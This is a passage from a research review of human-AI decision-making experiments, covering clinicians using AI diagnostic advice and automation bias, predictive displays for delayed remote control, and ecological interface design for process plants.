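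Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence than the first. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that some small experiments with disappointing results were never published. A second AI from another company rechecked the automated method's figures from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but this check was small, as were the researchers' own. Still, the two analyses agree closely, although they cover different generations of AI.

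A pooled analysis of language models in medicine by Wang and colleagues found a similar result, at least for the first comparison. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The gain varied with the model and the type of case, and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

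### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Crowdworkers supplied much of the data in these reviews, and experts might use advice better. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They randomly varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have. Part of the data covers 159 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays. The radiologists stated a probability for each possible finding.

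The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but the contextual information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, which is the correlation neglect described in the theoretical models. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI. A revision dated August 2026 reports the same findings.

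*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used the same data to train a rule for dividing cases between the AI, the radiologist and the radiologist with AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete confidence in the right answer, the rule scored about 0.025 higher than the best single arrangement. This modest gain assumes that the radiologists' time is free. As the assumed cost of their time rose, the rule sent more cases to the AI, and eventually all of them.

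### Doctors diagnosing with a language model

With a chatbot, unlike an X-ray classifier, the doctor has to decide what to ask. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) describes an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors were each given up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference works, and the other half had only the reference works. The doctors completed 244 cases, and graders scored their reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

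The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial couldn't rule out a useful gain. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each of them, and for sensible next steps. The final diagnosis earned at most two points, so the 92% isn't the share of patients GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. Long, orderly answers are likely to score well on such a scale.

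Two later trials found clear gains. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 58 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI that included language models. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 American doctors with the same cases and scoring scheme as Goh and colleagues. The trial used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the doctor's.

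| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Trained doctors in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the order | 87% |

The AI alone scored highest in all three trials, although its lead over the doctors with AI in the last trial was small enough to be due to chance. Everett and colleagues also give 90% for the AI alone in their summary, but this figure doesn't change the ranking.

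The gain for doctors varied far more, from 2 points to nearly 30. One likely reason is that Goh and colleagues left doctors to write their own questions, while Everett and colleagues had them paste in the whole case, which gave the AI all the information the doctor had. Training may matter too. But Everett and colleagues also changed the AI's instructions and demonstrated the procedure, and the Pakistani doctors had much more room to improve, so these trials can't show which factor explains the variation.

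Unlike diagnosis, many decisions about treatment have no right answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about what to do next for five patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those with reference works alone. According to *AI Consilium*, the doctors with GPT-4 also took longer and did not clearly do better than GPT-4 by itself.

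### When the suggestion is wrong

An average gain can hide serious harm in the cases where the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

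| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap in accuracy is the benefit of right ones. Measuring only the harm from wrong suggestions would require radiologists to read the same mammograms without any suggestion.

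In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored an average of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

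The training evidently did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. The trial also had no group without AI. It therefore shows that doctors did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they did worse than they would have done alone.

Both experiments used far more errors than a good system would make, 30% of the later suggestions in one and 50% in the other. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with a natural error rate. Pathologists worked with and without a model that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Accuracy improved with the AI more often than it fell. It fell in 32 readings, and the researchers judged that only 12 of these were made worse by a pathologist adopting the model's error,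 which is a tenth of the model's wrong predictions.

These results are compatible with those of the mammogram experiment. How often people follow a wrong suggestion depends on how hard the case is and how plausible the error looks, and the total harm depends on how often the AI errs. An AI that is rarely wrong can do little harm overall, even if people catch none of its mistakes. But a low average error rate does not protect a patient with an unusual disease.

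### Whether the person or the AI should go first

Everett and colleagues tested whether doctors do better when they make up their own minds before seeing the AI's opinion, as they should if automation bias comes from seeing the answer too early. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it after giving their own scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. They were also slightly faster.

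When doctors made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, their scores for diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The 12 lower scores suggest that judging first does not fully protect doctors against bad advice. The 83 unchanged cases must include some where doctors rejected good advice and others where their answers needed no change. Seeing the AI's advice first may have worked well here mainly because the AI was much better than the doctors. Early suggestions from a weaker AI would mislead them more often.

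The order can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis still shifted towards what the doctor had written. A second opinion influenced by the first is less useful as a check, and the doctor may take the agreement as confirmation.

Asking the person and the AI separately also lets a third party combine their answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled the diagnoses of people and AI models were more accurate than people alone or models alone, because people and models made different mistakes. Peng and colleagues proved that no simple rule can guarantee such a gain. A hospital could pool diagnoses this way only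 when it has time to collect several opinions.

People can also support an AI's decisions. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists and an AI each looked for a type of tumour on brain scans, first alone and then with the other's support. Both did better with support, and the radiologists' input corrected places where the AI alone had wrongly marked a tumour. Having radiologists support the AI makes use of human knowledge, but the AI makes the final decision, so this is no longer decision support in the usual sense.

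### Advice on request

Letting people choose whether to ask for advice, which seems a natural way to keep them thinking, did not prevent harm from AI errors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors did so. The errors still lowered the average score considerably. Because nobody in the trial received advice automatically, it can't show whether making advice optional reduced the harm. Another drawback of advice on request is that a doctor who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for it.

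### Stated confidence

In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, even though people have more reason to check a suggestion when the AI's confidence is 60% than when it is 99%. In the diabetes experiment, accuracy did improve when participants saw confidence levels, but only 18 people tested this version. They also saw the confidence levels on their third attempt at each question, so some of the improvement may have come from having another try.

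An outside rating of an AI's recommendations may be more useful than the AI's own. In 2026, Qazi's team tried outside ratings with 72 trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes two additions to the screen. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and the other showed a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three different language models. Doctors with these additions scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

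The traffic light is one of the few remedies tested on doctors in a randomised trial. We can't tell from the overall score whether the doctors rejected more wrong advice or accepted more right advice. The light is also a suggestion, and it can be wrong. If the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make a bad recommendation more convincing.

### Explanations

There is only weak evidence that people can detect an AI's mistakes if they see its reasons, though many researchers hoped they could. Explanations had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* cites, systematically biased suggestions made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. However, the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations. They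 treat this as a lead for further research, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in several ways.

One reason for the mixed results may be that participants rarely learn whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and 30 cases, and never told participants the correct answers. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback.

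When people got explanations but not the correct answers, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people got both, the pair did better by 0.30, although the margin of error included zero. Without explanations, giving people the correct answers made no clear difference. Explanations may help only when people can learn which kinds accompany right answers.

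This compares different studies, and the favourable figure is based on 24 effect sizes. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants received the correct answers. If Berger and colleagues are right, though, the standard experiment underestimates what experienced users can do, and explanations are more useful in work where people soon learn whether their decisions were correct. A radiologist, by contrast, may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer, and often never finds out.

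### Making people think first

The last remedy, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to interrupt people before they accept an answer. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs, which made participants either decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. Taken together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which makes those designs hard to introduce in a busy hospital.

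Reflection doesn't always improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues had an AI ask participants questions about its own suggestion, and found no significant improvement. They think the extra effort and suspicion may even have reduced performance. This is plausible, because an AI that is right 77.5% of the time gives people more good suggestions to reject than bad ones. Forcing people to reflect should help most when the AI is often wrong, or when a careful person can spot its errors.

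### From written cases to real patients

Nearly all these experiments simplify the decision. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models for diagnosis have used fixed written cases, whereas in its own experiment the AI made suggestions during a simulated consultation, while the doctor was still gathering information. In a written case, another clinician has already picked out the relevant facts and put them into words. This suits a language model well, but the doctor can't examine or question the patient. The high scores of AI alone therefore probably overstate how well it would compare with doctors on a ward.

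Other studies are further from high-risk work. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the tasks used in over 100 papers. The tasks included predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, but also counting jellybeans in a picture and choosing medicine for imaginary aliens. Such tasks need no expertise, which makes it easy to find participants, but Lai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real applications. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers gained less from generative AI than other participants did.

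Wrong answers in laboratory experiments harm nobody. The American doctors who diagnosed with GPT-4 received $100 to $200 for an hour's work, with no patient waiting and nobody holding them responsible. They might check advice more carefully if a life depended on it, or less carefully at the end of a night shift. An hour is also too short for habits to form. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 trials took any account of how people adapt to an algorithm.

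The AI has also changed. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, whereas the agents that read the papers for the 2026 meta-analysis ran on GPT-6 Astra. A better model gives doctors better advice, but it also raises the standard a doctor with AI has to beat to achieve complementarity. Rarer errors also make it harder to study how people respond to them. At the error rate of the lung pathology model, a doctor who judged six cases would see no wrong suggestion about 87% of the time.

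## Simulator experiments on predictive displays

Researchers measure how well people steer a vehicle or move a robot arm with and without a display of its estimated future state, because a predictive display doesn't propose an answer that people could follow or reject. Most of these experiments involve remote control, where the operator works from a picture that is already out of date.

### How the display makes up for a delay

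Suppose someone drives a vehicle by remote control at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and signals take 0.25 seconds each way. The driver's screen shows where the vehicle was 0.25 seconds ago, which is 2.5 metres behind where it is now. A steering command takes another 0.25 seconds to arrive, and the vehicle travels another 2.5 metres in that time, so the turn starts 5 metres beyond the position on the screen. If the driver brakes for an obstacle that looks 20 metres away, the vehicle has only 15 metres left in which to stop, even if the driver reacts instantly.

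A predictive display makes up for this in five steps:

1. The computer takes the vehicle's last reported position, speed and heading.
2. It adds the commands that the driver sent in the last half second, whose effects the picture doesn't show yet.
3. It runs a model of the vehicle forward to the moment when a new command would take effect.
4. It draws the result over the picture, for instance as an outline of the vehicle 5 metres further along the road.
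5. When the next report arrives, it starts again from there, so that errors don't build up.

The driver then steers the outline instead of the vehicle in the picture. Slow vehicles can need the same help if the delay is long enough. At 5 miles per hour, a rover on the Moon travels 5.8 metres during the 2.6-second round-trip delay.

The method works because the computer has the driver's commands and a fair model of how the vehicle responds to them. It has no such information about other people. If a child ran into the road a tenth of a second ago, the child isn't in the picture yet, and the outline of the vehicle doesn't warn the driver.

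### From submarines to air traffic control

According to Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, engineers first used predictor displays for submarines. A submarine's crew is on board, so there is no signal delay, but the vessel responds so slowly that it is hard to judge where a movement of the controls will take it. Warner's *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems* (1969) traces the method to Ziebolz and Paynter, who in 1953 proposed a computer model that would repeatedly simulate the craft's future on a fast time scale. Kelley developed the idea from 1960. In one of Kelley's submarine experiments, people could choose how far ahead the display looked, and they chose a shorter time as the speed rose.

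Every such forecast rests on an assumption about future commands, the simplest being that the operator keeps the controls as they are. With that assumption, the operator has to apply a different command briefly to the real craft to find out what it would do. Warner points out that this is a bad idea for aircraft pitch control, because even short, abrupt movements can strain the structure or upset the passengers. The alternative is to let the operator try a command on the model first and send it only if the predicted result looks right.

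How much this helps depends on the task. Warner cites McCoy and Frost's study of spacecraft meeting in orbit, where the aim was to save fuel. Displays that worked out a possible future command separately from the real controls reduced fuel use by 16% to 30%, compared with displays that assumed the present command would continue. In Warner's own experiment, people had to move a simulated object to a target as fast as possible, and the two kinds of prediction worked almost equally well unless decisions had to be very quick. Without prediction, results were more variable and generally got worse the further ahead people had to think.

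Air traffic controllers have even more reason to try out a command first, since they can't easily take back an instruction to a pilot. By 1970 engineers were simulating predictor displays for controllers guiding aircraft towards a runway. With a tool that has a trial mode, a controller could draw a new route, see whether it would bring two aircraft too close in ten minutes, and change it before instructing the pilots. Unlike a suggestion, this would still require the controller to think of the route. The alerts that Wickens and Colcombe tested on student pilots also depended on where other aircraft were heading, but they only signalled a predicted conflict, so the pilot had to look elsewhere to see how it would develop.

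### Moving and waiting

People can cope with a delay without a special display, but they work slowly. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how a delay affected the time people took to do a simple task with a remote manipulator. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, then found that most operators spontaneously made a move, waited to see the result, and moved again. They did this so regularly that Ferrell could use measurements made without a delay to predict how long a task would take with one.

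In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) had three students use a mechanical arm to stack blocks, move a peg from one hole to another and fit a plate over a peg, while watching on a television screen. A transmission delay of 3.5 seconds made the tasks take about ten times as long. All three students would make a move and then wait to see the result, though nobody had told them to. Each wait lasted slightly longer than the delay, so the final positioning, which needed many small moves, slowed down the most. The students also had trouble holding the control still while they waited, and their hands drifted.

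In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of delays for remote surgery, people began alternating between moving and pausing when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. This kept them accurate but made them slower. When the researchers imposed a pace that left no time for pauses, errors kept growing with the delay, and some people could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed.

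Moving and waiting is a sensible strategy if the scene stays still and there is no hurry. A block on a table will still be there in 3.5 seconds, but a bleeding vessel may look different, and a car in traffic keeps moving while its driver waits. Predictive displays are meant to let people act continuously again.

### Driving and handling with a predicted image

Verplank, who devised the ten levels of automation with Sheridan, tested this in the late 1970s with a simulated undersea vehicle. Sound carries so little data through water that the operator got only one picture every eight seconds, and each signal took a second to travel, so at least ten seconds passed between a command and the complete picture that showed its effect. Without prediction, operators had to move extremely slowly to follow the course, and took about five minutes and 40 pictures to cover half of it. When a square on the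 screen showed the vehicle's predicted position, they covered the whole course in three minutes with 23 pictures.

Those results are preliminary, as Verplank says, and the conditions were ideal. The simulated vehicle responded very simply and there were no currents, so the prediction could hardly be wrong.

*Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay* (Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn, 1966) reports a smaller benefit from a larger experiment. Thirty Stanford students steered along a winding road in a simulator with the delay of a lunar rover. A small disc marked where the vehicle would be once all the steering commands so far had taken effect. The table gives the typical steering error on flat ground as a multiple of the error without a delay, calculated from the paper's comparisons of variances.

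| Speed | Delay, no prediction | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| 3 mph | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 mph | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| 5 mph | 11.2 | 6.7 |

The disc reduced the error by 30% to 42% on flat ground, but the drivers still did far worse than without a delay. On simulated rough ground, the reduction was sometimes as small as 11%. The disc didn't account for the vehicle's rolling and pitching, so it may have been slightly misleading there.

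Braisted, who had designed this kind of predictor, was more optimistic. After testing it with a real vehicle on a football field, he concluded that drivers using the predictor under a delay could do nearly as well as drivers without a delay. The flat field does not by itself explain the difference, since the ground in the table was also flat.

The disc helped in every condition, but most drivers thought it was of little or no use. Leslie and colleagues suggest that the drivers were frustrated because they couldn't keep the disc on the road, even when they were steering well on average. They might also have blamed it for not making the task as easy as driving without a delay. Bach and colleagues found that research in safety-critical industries relies heavily on users' opinions, and a study that relied on them here would probably have rejected the disc even though it helped.

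Predictive displays for robot arms usually show a drawing of the arm. *Review of Teleoperator Research* (Sheridan, 1984) describes a line drawing that moves as soon as the operator moves the control, while the arm in the video follows after the delay. Sheridan reports that with delays of one to three seconds, the drawing reliably reduced task times by "50-150 percent". Task times can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure probably means that tasks took 50% to 150% longer without the drawing. If so, the drawing saved between a third and three fifths of the time.

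Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990) tested a similar display with a simple tapping task and found that the display improved performance significantly when the arm was moving freely and the delay was long. They concluded that general tasks in three dimensions would need either two views or a stereoscopic image, because a single flat view doesn't show how far away the arm is. *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay* (Bejczy, Kim and Venema, 1992) describes a later version, a "phantom" robot with perspective and lighting cues that make depth easier to judge. Free movement is easier to predict than contact, because once the arm touches something, the model also has to include the object, its weight and how it will slip or tip.

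For faster vehicles, the most important thing to predict well is heading. In *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues had 19 people drive a simulated military truck along an 810-metre track with a round-trip delay of about 0.9 seconds. Their method extrapolates the delayed signals without needing a full model of the truck. One version adds a simple steering model to predict the heading better. With prediction, the drivers were faster, kept closer to the centre line and turned the wheel less, and the steering model improved their performance further. Skilled and less skilled drivers benefited about equally, and the results did not differ significantly between constant and varying delays.

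Zheng and colleagues showed the whole scene as it would look from the truck's predicted position, instead of drawing an outline over an old picture. This is easy in a virtual world because the computer can draw the correct view from anywhere. On a real road, the computer has only the old camera picture, which may not include what is around the next corner.

In *Effect of variable transmission delays with a prediction cue on operator performance* (1985), an approximate predictor did not help people dock a simulated spacecraft with delays averaging 2.5 seconds. The task may have been too easy, or people may not have trusted a cue they could see was inaccurate. But *Model analysis of remotely controlled rendezvous and docking with display prediction* cites experimental evidence that predictor displays can substantially improve docking when delays are large. Overall, prediction seems to help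 most when the delay is long, the task is demanding and the model is good. Most of these experiments compared prediction with no help, though. Warner thought researchers should also compare it with partly automatic control, which might do the same job better.

### Views generated by a learned model

An outline shows where the vehicle will be when a new command takes effect, but the rest of the picture stays out of date. Generative video models, which can continue a scene from earlier frames, might replace the whole picture with a current one. Khalil and Kwon (2026) tested five ready-made models on scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*. Each model had to generate the next eight frames, about half a second of video. The table shows the error at the higher of the two resolutions tested, measured as the average difference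 between the generated and true colour values on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Model | Error | Time to generate eight frames |
|---|---|---|
| LTX 2B | 11.6 | 25 s |
| LTX 13B | 19.6 | 31 s |
| Wan I2V | 23.5 | 23 s |
| Wan VACE | 32.1 | 31 s |
| SVD 1.1 | 83.2 | 12 s |

To keep up with the camera, a model needed to generate the eight frames in 0.53 seconds. The fastest model took more than 20 times as long and was the least accurate. The larger LTX model was less accurate than the smaller one. At the lower resolution, SVD's error shrank over the eight frames, but its predictions weren't improving. Its pictures had probably drifted towards a generic scene that had little to do with the actual street.

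Khalil and Kwon used the models as published, on a single graphics card, and expect that training on driving scenes and faster software would narrow the gap. They did not compare the models with simply repeating the last real frame, so it's unclear whether even the best model improved on that. Nobody drove with the generated views, so the test measured the quality of the forecast but not its effect on a driver.

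Researchers have also built learned displays for robot arms and remote surgery, but Khalil and Kwon note that these were typically for structured settings, where less can change unexpectedly. *Multi-Agent Video Prediction* (2026) points out that frames sent over a mobile network may arrive late or not at all, and that when this happens a model has to keep its predictions stable and physically plausible for longer. Some researchers use learning to correct the control of the robot instead of the picture, as in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026).

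Generated views also bring a risk that outlines don't, because drivers can mistake them for camera footage. If a parked van hid a cyclist in the last real frame, the model may fill the space behind the van with empty road, and the driver can't tell that the camera never recorded that space. Keeping the last real frame on the screen, or marking the parts the model filled in, would at least give the driver a chance to check.

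### When the prediction is wrong

Warner cites an experiment by Bernotat in which even inaccurate predictions improved people's control of a simulated system. Kelley found the same, but with a less accurate model the predictions were useful over a shorter time and people took longer to learn the task.

The effect of an inaccurate model also depends on the kind of error. Chestnut, Sollecito and Troutman studied automatic systems for landing aircraft and found that the aircraft overshot when the model responded faster than it did. With a slower model, the whole system became as slow as the model. Warner expected inaccurate models to cause less trouble when a person is in control, because people can adapt to them.

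Small errors grow with the length of the forecast. If the predicted heading is wrong by 3 degrees, an outline 5 metres ahead is about 26 centimetres out of place. At 50 metres the error is about 2.6 metres, enough to put the outline in the wrong lane.

It is harder to tell whether operators notice such errors. With the displays that Sheridan and Bejczy describe, an operator can check the model by stopping and waiting for one full delay. The real arm should then come to rest exactly on the drawing, and any gap is the model's error. But the display is meant to make stopping unnecessary, so the operators who gain most from it have the fewest chances to check it. The computer could make the comparison itself each time a new picture arrives. Verplank proposed using the mismatch to correct the model for currents, and the display could also show it to the operator.

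Leslie, Verplank, Zheng and their colleagues tested people with a predictive model that worked fairly well throughout. They did not introduce a sudden fault to see how soon people would stop trusting it, so their experiments can't show whether a driver would follow the outline off the road if the model no longer matched the vehicle, for example on ice. This would be a form of automation bias, and the experiments on wrong suggestions give some reason to worry about it.

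A single line or outline also makes a prediction look more certain than it is. One remedy is a band that widens with time, like the one around the ward patient's predicted blood pressure. A band meant to contain 90% of outcomes should contain about 90% of them. It also has to be narrow enough to be useful, because a band that covers the whole road doesn't help the driver steer.

A band can mislead when the possible outcomes are distinct. If a car ahead will turn either left or right at a junction, the average forecast has it going straight on, which it will not do. Two separate paths would be more useful. A patient's blood pressure may recover with antibiotics or keep falling because of a bleed, and a line halfway between would describe neither case. Researchers have tried displaying risk trajectories in a hospital trial, where, unlike in a simulator, nobody knows the true future in advance.

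Warner describes displays that draw several paths at once to show how far the operator could turn or climb. These paths show the range of possible choices, whereas a band shows how uncertain the result of one choice is. A pilot who mistook a band for a set of paths might think that a dangerous outcome was avoidable when it depended on chance. None of the remote-driving experiments described here compared a single line with a band or several paths, so the case for showing uncertainty rests mainly on reasoning.

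### What simulators leave out

A simulator lets researchers repeat the same task with and without prediction, which is nearly impossible on a real road. But it is a poor place to study rare events. Zheng and colleagues' 19 drivers each completed 21 runs of about a minute, or less than seven hours of driving in total. Even if none of them had had an accident, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that accidents happened less often than about once every two hours. If a prediction failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the experiment would almost certainly have ended before a failure occurred.

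The drivers were also unusually well prepared. Their average age was 23, they had up to an hour of training, and they knew before each run whether there would be a delay and a prediction. Zheng and colleagues excluded two people who still struggled after the training and one who did not drive fast enough. The simulator did not use a real network, and the software received the exact length of each delay, which a real system would have to measure.

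Mistakes had few consequences in these experiments. If one of Black's students made an error that changed the task, such as knocking the objects out of place, Black stopped the trial and repeated it later, so the task times describe only successful attempts. In remote surgery or a nuclear plant, the failed attempts might matter far more than a few minutes saved on the others. Fear of failure could make operators more careful, or make them go back to moving and waiting even with a good prediction on the screen.

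Researchers can partly narrow this gap by trying the display on real machines before anyone depends on it. Verplank proposed simulating cable-free control with undersea vehicles that still had a cable. This would test the model against real currents, though the crew would still know that they had a cable.

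## Experiments on information-abundant displays

An information-abundant display puts related data side by side, shows values against their limits and lets the person see how one quantity affects another. The person also has to make the forecast, which a predictive display would provide. Researchers usually compare such a display with a plainer one for the same process, and measure how quickly and accurately people find out what is wrong.

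### A list of readings and a picture of the balance

Suppose an operator's list of readings shows water flowing into a tank at 10 litres a second and out at 6, and a volume of 3,120 litres. All three readings are within normal limits, so alarms on the separate readings would not sound. But at those rates the volume should rise by 240 litres a minute, and a minute ago it was 3,000 litres, so half of the expected rise is missing. Either the tank is leaking 2 litres a second or a sensor is wrong. To notice this, the operator has to remember the earlier volume and do two subtractions while watching dozens of other readings.

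A different display could show the mass balance with two lines. The slope of one shows how fast the water should be rising, given the two flows, and the slope of the other shows how fast it is rising. When the slopes differ, water is being lost. The display could show the energy balance the same way, by comparing the heat that enters the tank with the change in temperature. The operator still has to find the cause and choose what to do, because the display doesn't identify the leak or suggest closing a valve.

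*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) developed this idea into a general method. Rasmussen's laboratory in Denmark had reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, and concluded that the errors behind them arose when operators met situations that designers had not foreseen. Designers can write procedures and build alarms for the faults they expect, but operators have to improvise when something unforeseen happens, as it did at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

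A plant that works properly obeys certain constraints, such as the rule that water flowing in must either flow out or raise the level. A fault breaks at least one of them. Nobody knows beforehand which one it will be, so Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that the display has to show all the constraints that matter to the plant's goals. For process plants they use five levels of description:

1. The purpose of the plant, such as supplying water at a set rate and temperature.
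2. The flows of mass and energy, such as the balance in the tank.
3. General functions, such as storing and heating.
4. The components and their connections, such as which valve feeds which tank.
5. The appearance and position of the components.

An operator who sees a problem at an upper level can work down to the parts connected with it and ignore the others. Many control rooms instead have a separate indicator for each sensor, an approach Vicente and Rasmussen want to replace.

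They also argue that people should be able to see that a constraint is broken without calculating it. They cite an old experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people estimated a size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but some made extreme errors, so the spread of answers was over ten times as wide as it was by eye. Vicente and Rasmussen warn against generalising from this, because quick perception works only for people who have had time to get used to a display.

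### Routine and unforeseen faults in simulated plants

*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (Vicente, 1991) reports the first experiment on the method. It used DURESS, a simulation of two reservoirs with pumps, valves and heaters, to compare a display of the components and goals with one that also showed the flows of mass and energy. Novices and experts in the theory of heat and fluids watched short sequences in which the plant worked normally, had a fault, or broke the laws of physics. After 25 to 30 seconds, they had to diagnose what had happened and recall the readings. They had no training in diagnosis and were never told whether they were right, so that they couldn't rely on habit.

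The added levels improved diagnosis, but mainly among the experts. People who remembered the flows and balances accurately also tended to diagnose accurately, whereas memory for valve settings and similar details made no significant difference. This fits the idea that showing balances helps people who already understand them. Beginners in a hospital or plant might benefit little from the same display.

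Participants in that experiment only watched the simulation. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month study in which people ran a later version themselves, including startup, shutdown, and routine and non-routine faults. One group used an ecological display and the other a traditional diagram of pipes and instruments. The ecological group detected and compensated for faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately, although individuals differed a great deal. The advantage probably wasn't due to novelty, because the study lasted far longer than most of the experiments on suggestions.

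In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested the method on a simulated power station, a much more complex system than two reservoirs. Six licensed crews worked in a full simulator of the type of reactor they normally ran. The ecological displays covered the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern the six turbine operators. Each operator used three kinds of display: a computer version of the original wall panels, an improved version with small trend graphs, and the ecological one. The alarms were the same in all three. Procedures could resolve the faults in three of the scenarios but not in the other three.

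Process experts had written down the best responses in advance, and one of them scored the operators as they worked. The ecological displays had a marked advantage only before the first alarm in scenarios with unforeseen faults. They made no difference once an alarm had sounded or when a procedure covered the fault.

Lau and colleagues had expected the displays to help throughout the unforeseen faults, because solving the problem after the alarm should also depend on understanding the plant. They may have found no benefit after the alarm because an alarm directs attention to the right area whatever the display looks like. But six operators are too few to rule out a moderate benefit in the other situations. The person scoring the operators also watched them live, so presumably knew which display they were using.

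Anokhin (2017) reports that a series of experiments at nuclear plants found considerably lower mental load, reaction times and error rates with ecological displays. However, *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) reviews 25 years of the approach and notes several usability concerns and misconceptions that emerged as researchers applied it beyond process control.

### Which data are worth showing when time is short

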